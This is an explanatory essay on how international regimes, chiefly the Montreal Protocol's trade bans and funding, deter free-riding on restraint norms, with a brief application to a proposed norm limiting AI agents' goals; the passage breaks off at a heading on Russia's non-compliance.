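# Precedents for enforcing technology-use restraint against free-riding defectors

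## The free-rider problem and four attempts to solve it

A restraint norm is a shared rule not to use a technology, or to use it only within set limits. States have agreed to stop making refrigerants that damage the ozone layer and to give up poison gas. Fishing nations accept limits on their catch, and athletes a ban on performance-enhancing drugs. Each rule tempts actors to break it, because one that does so while the others comply often gains an advantage. What makes actors comply anyway?

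Four international regimes have worked on that question for decades: the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, the anti-doping system in sport, fishing quotas and the controls on illegal fishing, and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their record is relevant to a newer proposal that companies and governments limit the goals of the AI agents they run (AI systems that act on their own to pursue a goal).

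### Free-riding

Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that tend to produce it: what each member of a group receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member probably gives up more by contributing than they get back, and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do. The contribution may be money or labour, or it may be restraint, as when a factory limits its pollution. The encyclopedia calls problems of the second type "constraint cases", and all four regimes deal with them. The economist Vilfredo Pareto described the temptation in 1916. If everybody refrains from some act, everybody gains a little. If one person then does it, the community loses very little, while that person gains far more than their share of the loss.

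Suppose ten states use a harmful chemical, and each state that gives it up loses 3 units of welfare but brings a gain of 1 to all ten, itself included. If all ten give it up, each gains 10, loses 3 and ends with 7. A state that keeps using the chemical while the other nine abstain ends with 9. However many others abstain, a state is 2 better off using the chemical, because abstaining loses it 3 and gains it only 1. If all ten states reason this way, each ends with 0. Game theorists call this a many-player prisoner's dilemma. In some milder free-rider problems, an actor may find it worthwhile to contribute alone when few others will and the good matters a great deal.

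A defector is an actor that gains by breaking a restraint norm or by staying outside it. In theory, patient players who expect to meet again can sustain cooperation by threatening to withdraw it. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, doubts that this result carries over to treaties, because it assumes that the parties never renegotiate, and real parties often do. After a breach, the injured states may prefer a new deal to a long punishment that would also hurt them, and the defector can foresee that. With three or more players, Barrett writes, there may be no self-enforcing treaty that sustains full cooperation. He adds that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the largest gains, because those cases require the harshest penalties.

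### Joining and complying

A state can defect from a treaty by declining to join, which is a failure of participation, or by joining and then breaking the rules, which is a failure of compliance. A state that has not joined breaks no promise by carrying on as before, and one that has joined can usually leave by giving notice. National law has less trouble with non-participation because a legislature can bind every firm on its territory whether or not the firm agrees, while no authority has that power over states.

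Barrett argues that participation is harder to secure than compliance, and that a treaty that secures participation gets compliance "free-of-charge". He reasons that the worst breach a party would want to commit is to behave as it would have outside the treaty. A penalty large and credible enough to deter states from staying out will therefore deter that breach too, and lesser breaches need only lesser penalties.

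States comply with most of the treaties they sign, and scholars disagree about how to interpret this. Some hold that custom and reputation produce compliance, so treaties can manage without penalties. Others hold that governments agree only to what they would have done anyway. Barrett finds both readings incomplete because they leave out participation. He describes a treaty that every country joins and complies with, but that asks too little because nobody was willing to carry out the punishments a more demanding one would have needed. All the parties are then free-riding a little, which neither membership figures nor compliance rates would reveal.

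Staying outside an agreement can also do damage beyond the outsider's own conduct, because when members cut back an activity, some of it may move to non-parties. This shift is known as leakage.

### The deterrence condition

For an actor that a rule already binds, the economics of crime supplies a simple test. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. In the plainest version, which leaves attitudes to risk aside, a rational actor complies when

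g < p × F

where g is the gain from cheating, p the probability of getting caught and F the penalty. If cheating brings in 100 and the chance of detection is 2%, then F must exceed 100 ÷ 0.02, or 5,000. Here F stands for everything the cheat loses. An enforcer that also confiscates the original 100 needs a fine of only a little over 4,900 on top.

The condition assumes that punishment follows detection promptly and without fail. If enforcers carry out only half of the penalties they threaten, the expected penalty halves, and the threatened penalty has to double to compensate. Delay also weakens fines. For an actor that discounts the future at 10% a year, a fine of 5,000 payable in five years is equivalent to one of about 3,100 today.

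| Circumstances | Penalty needed to deter a gain of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2% detection, penalty certain and immediate | more than 5,000 |
| 20% detection, penalty certain and immediate | more than 500 |
| 2% detection, half of penalties carried out | more than 10,000 |
| 2% detection, penalty certain but five years late | more than about 8,050 |
| 2% detection, half carried out, five years late | more than about 16,100 |

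In theory, then, a regime can make up for poor detection with harsh penalties. Becker argued that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to let p fall towards zero and raise F to match, because catching people costs money. Evidence on how people behave suggests otherwise. Tyler (2024), summarising research on deterrence, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, argues more narrowly that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

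In one of Nagin's examples, federal prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, sought much longer sentences for people with felony records who committed gun crimes, and researchers found no apparent deterrent effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two qualifying convictions faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of a comparable group, though the cost of such sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. A randomised trial with people who had not paid court-ordered fines found that the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. These examples all concern individuals facing police and courts. Governments and companies may calculate more carefully, so the ranking is only a presumption for them. Nagin's point that an arrest brings censure and loss of standing, whatever the sentence, does seem to apply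 to them, because they also have reputations to lose.

Nagin points out that the p in the formula is itself a product of several probabilities, one for each stage between the offence and the sanction. If inspectors notice one violation in ten, can prove half of those, and win agreement on a sanction in 40% of the proven cases, the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, the 2% used in the example. Better instruments would raise only the first of these probabilities.

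The findings on delay are less settled. Nagin notes that theory gives no clear prediction except for fines, since a person may well prefer to get other unpleasant punishments over with. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues varied when punishment arrived and when participants learned whether they faced it. They found a U-shaped relation, with deterrence weakest at intermediate delays. This result is a reason not to treat the discounting in the table as a law of behaviour.

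Between states, severe penalties have a further limitation. Barrett observes that punishing a country usually hurts the countries that punish it, and that larger punishments hurt them more. Larger threats are therefore less believable. Suppose a penalty of 5,000 has a 90% chance of being carried out after detection, and a penalty of 20,000 has only a 20% chance. If the chance of detection is 2%, the expected penalties are 90 and 80, so the larger threat deters less. Each state would also prefer to let others do the punishing, which makes enforcement itself a free-rider problem.

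### The four regimes

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. It controls the production and consumption of nearly 100 manufactured chemicals that damage the layer and were long common in refrigeration and air-conditioning. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*, the protocol has universal membership, with 198 parties. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that developing countries also have binding targets, but on a later timetable. A defector would go on making or using the old chemicals while others paid to replace them. The parties enforce the protocol themselves. They report their data every year, deal with non-compliance jointly and, under Article 4, refuse imports of the chemicals from non-parties. After the parties' meeting in November 2026, the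 Ozone Secretariat reported that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out.

In sport, the restraint is a ban on substances and methods listed by the World Anti-Doping Agency, which sports bodies and governments set up in 1999. Its code binds athletes and their support staff through the federations that admit them to competition. An athlete who dopes against clean rivals stands to win medals and income, and a government that wants medals may help. The gain is relative, because if every finalist took the same drug to the same effect, the order of finish would not change and all of them would face the health risk. National anti-doping organisations and international federations collect samples and bring cases, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne hears appeals.

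Fishing quotas limit how much of a stock each country or vessel may take. A boat that exceeds its quota sells the extra fish at once, while everyone who fishes the stock bears the damage. Coastal states now control fishing up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Barrett notes that this extension brought most of the world's commercial fisheries under national authority. Iceland claimed four miles in 1930 and 200 by 1975, and could then keep foreign fleets out and manage its fishery better. States still need agreements to manage fish that migrate or straddle boundaries, and regional organisations set many of the catch limits for these fish. On the high seas, the state where a ship is registered is mainly responsible for enforcement. Some owners choose a flag of convenience by registering in a state that does little to control its ships.

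The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* reports 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. A defector might hope to gain an advantage over an unprepared enemy or to terrorise civilians. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with about 500 employees, receives the parties' declarations and inspects their facilities, but leaves punishment to the states. Verification is complicated because many of the relevant chemicals are dual-use, with permitted as well as prohibited uses.

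### The proposed norm for AI agents

Under the proposed AI norm, deployers (the companies, people or states that give AI agents their goals and run them) would agree to run only limited-ambition agents. Such an agent has a bounded goal, a cap on the resources it may use and a point at which it stops. The norm would exclude open-ended agents, which are instructed to increase some quantity, such as profit, without limit. The reasoning is that an agent with a finite task has less use for ever more money, computing power or influence. As of December 2026, no law or international agreement appears to contain such a rule.

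Suppose two competing sales firms have each promised to run agents with instructions such as "win 200 new customers this quarter, spend no more than $50,000, then stop". Each firm earns 10 if both keep the promise. If one secretly tells its agent to maximise profit, the agent continues past the 200th customer and goes after the rival's accounts, so that firm earns 14 and the rival earns 5. If both switch, they bid up advertising and undercut each other's prices, and each earns 7. Each firm earns more by switching whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither switched. Cheating on a rival that keeps its promise gains a firm 4, so with a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 40 to deter it. Two trading firms would face the same choice if one agent had to stop at a fixed position and the other could keep buying.

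These figures and the assumption that the open-ended agent earns more are invented. The agent might instead run up costs or drive customers away, and firms would then need little persuading to keep to the norm. If it does earn more, a firm can defect either by operating from a country that has not adopted the rule or by signing up and quietly changing the instruction.

Published work on restraint in AI has mostly dealt with weapons. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Megan Lamberth and Scharre consider a total ban on military AI unworkable but think states could prohibit some applications if the rule is clear and they can verify one another's compliance. One of their precedents, the international ban on blinding lasers, resembles a rule about goals because it prohibits weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness rather than limiting a laser's power. That ban has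 held so far. However, a laser's design gives inspectors some evidence of its purpose, whereas an agent's goal may be a line of text that the deployer can rewrite in a minute.

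## Trade bans on countries that stay outside: the Montreal Protocol

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol was meant to discourage countries from staying outside the treaty. It requires parties to stop trading in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-parties. A country that declined to join would lose foreign suppliers, and if it made the chemicals itself, it would lose foreign customers too. This threat probably explains part of the treaty's universal membership. Financial aid explains another part, and may have mattered more for some countries.

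### What Article 4 prohibits

The treaty first controlled five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols, foams and electronics cleaning, and three halons, used mainly in fire extinguishers. It took effect in January 1989, and the original Article 4 gave parties one year from then to ban imports of these chemicals from non-parties, so the import ban began in January 1990.

The original export ban was narrower, binding only developing-country parties, and was to start in 1993. Industrialised parties faced an accounting rule instead. The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-party would have recorded consumption of 70 tonnes under the old rule and 100 under the new one. According to the OECD's *Experience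 with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the rule gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. Amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 extended the export ban to all parties.

As the parties brought more chemicals under control, they added bans with later dates.

| Chemicals | Imports from non-parties banned | Exports to non-parties banned |
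|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons | January 1990 | January 1993 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| HBFCs (related to halons) | June 1995 | June 1995 |
| HCFCs (weaker substitutes for CFCs) | January 2004 | January 2004 |

A country that has not ratified an amendment to the protocol counts as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment controls, even if it is a party for others. In 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol but only 72 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, so the other 91 were non-parties for HBFCs.

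Article 4 also covers products that contain the chemicals, since a factory in a non-party could otherwise export refrigerators filled with CFCs. The parties' list of these products took effect in May 1992 and names vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and prepolymers, which are ingredients for foam. Parties that had not objected to the list had a year to ban imports of these goods from non-parties. The parties drew up no such lists for the chemicals added in 1990 and 1992. The phase-out of those chemicals was due to finish before any product ban could start, and by then the main producers had joined.

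The drafters also considered a ban on goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, from electronics to flash-frozen food. A panel of technical experts studied the idea in 1993 and advised against it. Laboratories could find residues in some goods, at great expense, but the CFC solvents used to make electronics left no detectable trace. The parties accepted the advice at their meeting in Bangkok that year. The provision is still in the treaty, so they could in principle revive the idea.

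Article 4 also requires parties to discourage the export to non-parties of equipment and know-how for making or using most of the controlled chemicals. Parties must not offer new subsidies, credits or insurance for such exports. Equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals, or for developing alternatives, is exempt.

Paragraph 8 lets parties trade with a non-party despite the bans if their joint meeting finds that the non-party fully complies with the treaty's limits and trade rules and has submitted data to prove it. Victor (1996) reports in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that the responsible committee examined data from 22 states and accepted the data from 13 of them. A government that disliked the treaty but gave up the chemicals could therefore avoid the bans, which made them easier to defend as a measure against free-riding.

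### Limits on consumption as well as production

Negotiators argued at length over what to limit. The European Community had preferred a cap on production capacity, while the United States had proposed controls on the uses of CFCs, starting with aerosols. The treaty limits both production and consumption, and the combination reduces leakage.

Suppose a party makes and uses 100 tonnes of a controlled substance a year and has to cut by half. If the treaty limited only production, the party could make 50 tonnes and import the other 50 from a non-party, whose factories would expand to meet the demand, and just as much would reach the atmosphere. If the treaty limited only consumption, the party's factories could go on making 100 tonnes and sell the surplus abroad. With both limits, extra imports push the party over its consumption limit, and extra exports don't raise its production limit. Barrett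 (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that a limit on consumption promotes participation because it reduces leakage. A government has less reason to fear joining if its industry won't lose business to outsiders.

The trade bans prevented more of the leakage. A company that moved its CFC plant to a non-party could not sell the output back to any party. But it could still sell within the non-party, as could any local producer. This gap was serious in the late 1980s because China and India together had nearly 40% of the world's people, and their use of CFCs was likely to grow quickly as more households could afford refrigerators. No border measure could stop CFCs from being made and sold within those countries, so they had to join.

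### How a ban can tip countries into joining

Barrett (1997) modelled trade sanctions in environmental treaties. As Hagen and Schneider (2017) summarise the result in *Boon or Bane*, a trade ban combined with a minimum participation clause may help to sustain full cooperation among identical countries. Under such a clause, a treaty binds no one until enough states have joined.

An invented example shows why the two work together. Take 100 equal countries that all trade with one another. Complying with the treaty costs a country 30, after allowing for whatever it gains from its own restraint. Parties and non-parties may not trade, and each country loses 1 for every trading partner on the other side of the line. If k of the other 99 countries have joined, a country that joins pays 30 and loses its trade with the 99 − k outsiders. A country that stays out loses its trade with the k members.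 Joining is cheaper when

30 + (99 − k) < k

which holds from k = 65 upwards.

| Other countries that have joined | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129 | 0 |
| 40 | 89 | 40 |
| 64 | 65 | 64 |
| 65 | 64 | 65 |
| 99 | 30 | 99 |

A treaty with this kind of trade ban has two stable outcomes, one in which no country joins and one in which every country does. No country wants to join first, but once all have joined, none wants to leave. The ban then stops no trade because no country is outside the treaty. The difficulty is getting from the first outcome to the second.

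A minimum participation clause set at 66 members would help with that. Until the 66th country ratifies, nobody has to give up the chemical or any trade, so the early signatories run no risk. After that, every remaining outsider is better off joining. The 66th country could still block the treaty by refusing to ratify. But if it expects the rest to follow, it can expect to lose only the 30, and it should ratify if it values everyone else's restraint at more than that.

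Under Article 16, the Montreal Protocol was to enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. The consumption requirement was harder to meet than the number of ratifications. American industry used about a third of all the CFCs produced in 1987, so without the United States almost every other consumer would have had to ratify. Weighting by consumption also brought in the markets whose loss would hurt outsiders most. Because some countries matter more than others as trading partners, a ban that covers the United States, Japan and the European Community can persuade an exporting country to join long before two-thirds of the world's governments have.

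The example assumes that members would carry out their threat to cut off trade, even if doing so hurt them. Barrett argues that leakage made this threat credible. A party that had committed to giving up CFCs stood to lose production to non-parties if it kept its borders open, and a trade ban prevented that loss. Its own manufacturers, who had to pay for substitutes, had good reason to want cheap CFC goods kept out. A party also gave up few imports of the chemicals under the ban, since its consumption limit was already restricting them.

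Barrett contrasts this with a border tax that exactly offsets the foreign producer's advantage. Such a tax would stop leakage, but an outsider could keep free-riding without further penalty. A complete ban also pressures the outsider to join.

### South Korea and India

South Korea is the best evidence that the threat worked. Its production of the controlled chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and the OECD judges that it could probably have become self-sufficient. A ban on buying the chemicals abroad would therefore not have hurt it for long. Early estimates of the cost of adapting were also much higher than the aid it could expect. But South Korea exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and Article 4 threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined on 27 February 1992, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention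 for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

Much of the danger to those exports must have come from the proposed ban on goods made with CFCs, since electronics firms used CFCs mainly as cleaning solvents. The parties dropped that ban the following year as unworkable. The threat seems to have helped bring in an important producer before anyone had established that customs officers could not enforce the ban.

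India's case is more mixed. The government at first resisted joining and planned to produce and use more CFCs. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* gives two reasons why India changed course in 1992: its potential export market was shrinking as more countries signed, and the richer parties had promised to help pay for the phase-out. India and China had both made clear that they would join only with adequate funding. Joining did not require India to cut back at once, because developing countries had ten extra years to comply. Its consumption of CFCs and halons, weighted by the damage each does to ozone, rose from 2,390 tonnes in 1986 to 7,000 in 1994.

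The order of events suggests that the bans alone would not have been enough. The treaty had contained the trade provisions since 1987, but apart from Mexico, very few developing countries had joined before the London meeting of 1990. Membership grew rapidly after the parties agreed there on a fund for developing countries. The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of the bans and the fund, but suggests a sequence that resembles the tipping example. In that sequence, the money brought in India and China, the market open to non-parties shrank, and the trade bans then made joining the better choice for almost every other country.

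Accession dates are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Papua New Guinea, Paraguay and Samoa joined in the last three months of 1992, and Seychelles, Romania, Saudi Arabia and Peru joined in the first three months of 1993. The export ban on the main CFCs began on 1 January 1993, and the ban on listed products was due by May 1993. However, the parties also made the fund permanent in the months when these countries joined, so a government that joined then could have been responding to either the bans or the fund.

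The threat of trade sanctions also had a drawback. Victor writes that many developing countries joined to avoid the sanctions without knowing how they would meet their obligations. They were then wary of any strong procedure for handling violations, and the one the parties adopted was weak. According to Patrick Széll, who chaired the group of lawyers that drafted it, the more the treaty demanded, the less strictly the parties were willing to supervise one another. This complicates Barrett's argument that a treaty which secures participation needs nothing more to secure compliance, because countries pressured into joining may have good reason to weaken enforcement.

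### Whether anyone ever imposed the bans

Barrett wrote in 2008 that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions "have not been imposed" because the threat alone had changed behaviour. Barrett therefore considered them better than the sanctions of the World Trade Organization, whose members have had to carry out some of their threats.

This is too strong as a statement about law. The import ban took effect in 1990, and the wider bans followed on the dates in the table. Some countries stayed outside for years afterwards, including Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Somalia, which did not join until 2001. From 1993, every party had a duty to refuse them the main CFCs unless they had won an exemption. Nine of the 22 states whose data the committee examined had not qualified for an exemption at that point.

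It is harder to establish whether parties carried out this duty. Victor, writing in 1996, considered it an open question. If they did, the effect on the last countries to join was probably small, since these were mostly poor states that used few of the chemicals and exported little that contained them. Countries with substantial trade at stake had generally joined before the bans could do them much harm, which is close to what Barrett's model predicts. The account of India's accession is harder to reconcile with his statement, because by that account India was already losing potential customers when it joined.

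The clearest use of trade restrictions was against a member, Russia. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine told the other parties that they were likely to miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC consumption. Russia was the only major CFC producer among them, and it hoped to earn foreign currency by selling recycled chemicals abroad. Over Russia's objection, the parties barred other former Soviet states from re-exporting Russian supplies. The decision was ambiguous about Russia's direct sales to developing countries, but it gave other governments grounds for refusing Russian shipments. Victor writes that, depending on how the decision is read, it was the first substantial trade sanction under the treaty.

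The parties have been more reluctant to impose trade bans on one another than on outsiders. In 1997 they agreed that every party should license its imports and exports of the chemicals, but they rejected a proposal to ban trade with parties that failed to set up a licensing system. They did bar any party still producing a chemical after its phase-out date from exporting used or recycled stocks of it. Barrett points out that if sanctions apply only to non-parties, a country could join to escape them and then ignore the limits.

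### Models in which sanctions fail

Economists have since studied whether trade sanctions could hold a climate treaty together, with less encouraging results. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled two groups of countries that differ in how much fuel they want and how much climate damage they suffer. Members of the agreement threaten to stop trading with free riders. Depending on how different the two groups are, the embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases the threat would hold a global agreement together if outsiders believed it, but members would not want to carry it out. Payments between members can make the threat credible in some of these cases.

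Hagen and Schneider examined retaliation, which most earlier studies had ruled out by assumption. In their model, members put a tariff on imports from outsiders and outsiders answer with the same tariff. A tariff brings some gain to the country that charges it, but it costs the target more, so two countries that tax each other both lose. A member of a coalition of k countries, out of N in total, is in such a fight with the N − k outsiders. If it left, it would be in a fight with the k − 1 remaining members. Sanctions therefore strengthen the coalition only if k − 1 is greater than N − k, or

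k > (N + 1) ÷ 2

With 100 countries, that means 51 or more. In a smaller coalition, sanctions give members a reason to leave. The invented example above has the same structure, and its compliance cost of 30 raises the critical size from 51 members to 66.

Hagen and Schneider also ran a simulation with 15 regions and realistic trade flows. When outsiders could not retaliate, a 1% tariff was enough to keep all 15 in a coalition if the regions valued climate damage at $12.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide. At $100 per tonne, a 10% tariff was needed. When outsiders could retaliate, a world with no cooperation became stable in every scenario. With damage at $50 or $100 per tonne and a 1% tariff, no coalition survived. In most scenarios, the coalition that would have formed without sanctions collapsed when sanctions were added.

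These models describe tariffs on all goods and embargoes in a world that runs on fossil fuels, so they do not show that the Montreal bans were useless. The Montreal bans covered a narrow group of products that members were giving up anyway, which left outsiders little to retaliate against in the same market. An outsider could have restricted trade in other goods, but an export-dependent country such as South Korea would have risked far more than it could gain. The models do suggest that it matters whether a treaty gains wide membership before it restricts trade. The Montreal Protocol's first members accounted for most of the world's consumption of the controlled substances, but the same bans could have driven members out of a treaty that began with a few small economies.

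### The Kigali Amendment

In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to amend the protocol to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that had replaced CFCs in much of the world's cooling equipment. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but some warm the climate thousands of times more than the same amount of carbon dioxide. Barrett has presented the amendment as a model for climate agreements that each deal with a single industry or group of gases.

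The amendment extends Article 4 to HFCs, but only from 1 January 2033 and provided that at least 70 parties have ratified it. Parties must then ban HFC imports from non-parties and exports to them. As with earlier amendments, a country that belongs to the Montreal Protocol but has not ratified this one will count as a non-party for HFCs.

By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The ban on HFC trade with countries that stay outside does not start until 2033, so none of the 176 had lost any HFC trade before ratifying. Some may have ratified to avoid the future ban, but there were other motives. Inside Climate News reports that in the United States, chemical companies and Republican senators pressed the first Trump administration to join. Developing countries that ratify can also draw on the protocol's fund.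 The high number of ratifications is therefore weak evidence that trade bans get countries to join.

The 22 parties that have not ratified the Kigali Amendment include Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine. Any that still have not ratified it by 2033 will be unable to trade HFCs lawfully with at least 176 countries, unless a meeting of the parties finds that they already comply with the amendment's limits.

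## Substitutes, few producers and payments in the ozone phase-out

The trade bans penalized countries that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol, and other conditions made joining easier. A few chemical companies dominated the CFC business, and the largest came to expect higher profits from substitutes than from CFCs. Developing countries, which had less to gain from the switch, got money and later deadlines.

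### Why producers came to support controls

The American company DuPont was the largest CFC producer. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Because so few companies made CFCs, governments could limit them at the factory instead of policing millions of refrigerator owners. The United States carried out its first cuts by giving tradable quotas to five domestic producers and several importers.

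When two chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone, the industry fought regulation. A DuPont spokesman said that businesses tied to CFCs brought in more than $8 billion a year and employed over 200,000 Americans. The company asked for two or three more years of research but pledged to stop production if credible research found a significant threat. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) recounts that Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and that in 1978 the government banned CFCs in all but essential aerosols.

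The ban left American producers with idle capacity, and for more than a decade the price of CFCs rose no faster than inflation. European firms kept selling to aerosol makers, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. DuPont spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). It dropped the research in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

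British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and strict American regulation began to look likely. In a September 1986 position statement, DuPont backed an international protocol to limit emissions. It estimated that substitutes could reach the market in volume in about five years if there were incentives. The company still saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels and did not call for a phase-out.

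Maxwell and Briscoe explain the change largely by profit. DuPont earned thin margins on the two main CFCs and had to offer large customers discounts. The substitutes were projected to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Making them took sophisticated chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep smaller rivals out. Falkner notes that the big producers also had the research budgets, the worldwide presence and the experience from the 1970s.

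Buyers could afford the higher price of substitutes because CFCs were a small part of the cost of their products. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs. A substitute at ten times the price adds $18, or less than 4%. No manufacturer would pay even that voluntarily if its competitors did not, so the market for substitutes depended on a ban. The ban also had to cover foreign rivals. DuPont, which had the most CFC business to lose, warned that without broad participation, other manufacturers would move production to countries outside the treaty. It therefore had a commercial reason to want free-riders brought in.

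DuPont probably did not act for profit alone. It would have preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, and it accepted the treaty's 50% cut partly because it expected American law to require more. In March 1988, within a week of a scientific report of ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Its executives attributed the decision to the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the science only sped up a move the company had begun in 1986.

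Producers also did not make all the profits expected from the phase-out. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs, one of the main groups of substitutes.

### How ready the substitutes were

The treaty was signed before replacements were ready for key uses of CFCs, mainly refrigeration, so existing replacements can't fully explain its success. DuPont had identified several candidates by 1980, and one of them, HCFC-22, was in large-scale production, but the others still needed toxicity tests, factories and redesigned equipment. In March 1988, six months after the signing, DuPont officials thought that alternatives for these uses were at least five years away, as the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses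 Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported.

Most of the work on CFC substitutes followed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont committed over $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. Thirteen producers from around the world pooled their safety testing. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, the main new refrigerant, before 1993; a year later DuPont was promising it by the end of 1990. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) finds that the protocol increased both science and innovation on alternatives. According to a research summary of the paper, almost all of the innovation on CFC substitutes came after the protocol.

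The treaty's accounting rules also kept costs down. Its limit applied to the five main CFCs as a group, weighted by the damage each does to ozone, so a country could start with whichever was easiest to replace. Parties could also transfer production among themselves, so one underused factory could close and another could run at an efficient scale. Case studies that the OECD cites found that many American industries gave up CFCs faster, more cheaply or with greater environmental benefit than anyone had predicted, although the industries had argued that no affordable alternatives existed.

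### Later deadlines for developing countries

The treaty gives extra time to "Article 5 parties", developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year. Under the original terms, they could increase their use up to a ceiling for ten years and then had another ten years to halve it. Later agreements replaced the halving with a complete phase-out but kept the delay.

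| Chemicals | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | phase-out by end of 1995 | phase-out by 2010 |
| Halons | phase-out by end of 1993 | phase-out by 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | phase-out by end of 1995 | phase-out by 2015 |
| HFCs | limits from 2019, 85% cut by 2036 | limits from 2024 or 2028, cuts of 80% by 2045 or 85% by 2047 |

The delay let developing countries adopt substitutes after richer countries had paid to develop them. In the meantime, industrialised countries were allowed to exceed their own production limits by up to 15% to supply developing countries, which was meant to discourage new CFC factories.

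This arrangement divided the world market. In 1997 African governments complained that imports of used refrigerators were tying them to obsolete technology, and they proposed export controls. The other parties agreed only to recommend such measures. Because production for developing countries was legal, smugglers could also pass off shipments of new CFCs as exempt.

### The Multilateral Fund

The Multilateral Fund, which the parties agreed on in London, pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing countries, meaning the extra costs that the treaty causes. If a factory must spend $2 million to convert a production line and would have spent $500,000 on new equipment anyway, the incremental cost is $1.5 million.

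A government first works with one of four agencies (the World Bank and three UN bodies) to list its uses of the chemicals and plan their replacement. A committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from industrialised ones then approves the plan and individual projects. It seeks consensus, but can decide by vote if two-thirds of each group agree. Industrialised countries contribute according to the scale used for UN dues.

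The parties set the fund at $160 million for 1991–1993, plus $80 million to cover China and India joining. They agreed on $510 million for the next three years and $540 million for 1997–1999. By 1997 the World Bank had $250 million of projects meant to eliminate the use of over 50,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by ozone damage, at a cost of roughly $5,000 a tonne. Spending lagged behind approvals. The UN Development Programme had $158 million of projects by then but had paid out only $62 million.

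In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029. The Ozone Secretariat reports that $360 million of this is new contributions and $335 million is carried over. The protocol's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica, so the package covers 41% to 57% of it. The panel expects a need of $1.1–1.3 billion for 2030–2032 and $600–700 million for 2033–2035.

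The Secretariat calls the package adequate, and the large carryover suggests that a shortage of cash has not been the only constraint on spending. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) records that almost all parties have met their first HFC targets. But the treaty states that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on this funding, so a government that misses a later target could cite the shortfall as its excuse.

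A grant makes the deterrence condition easier to meet by reducing the gain from cheating. If compliance costs a country 100 and the fund pays 80, the gain from cheating drops to 20. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter cheating falls from more than 500 to more than 100. The fund can also withhold its money, which adds to the penalty. Victor found one such threat up to 1995, against Mauritania for failing to report data, and it worked almost at once.

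### Russia's failure to comply

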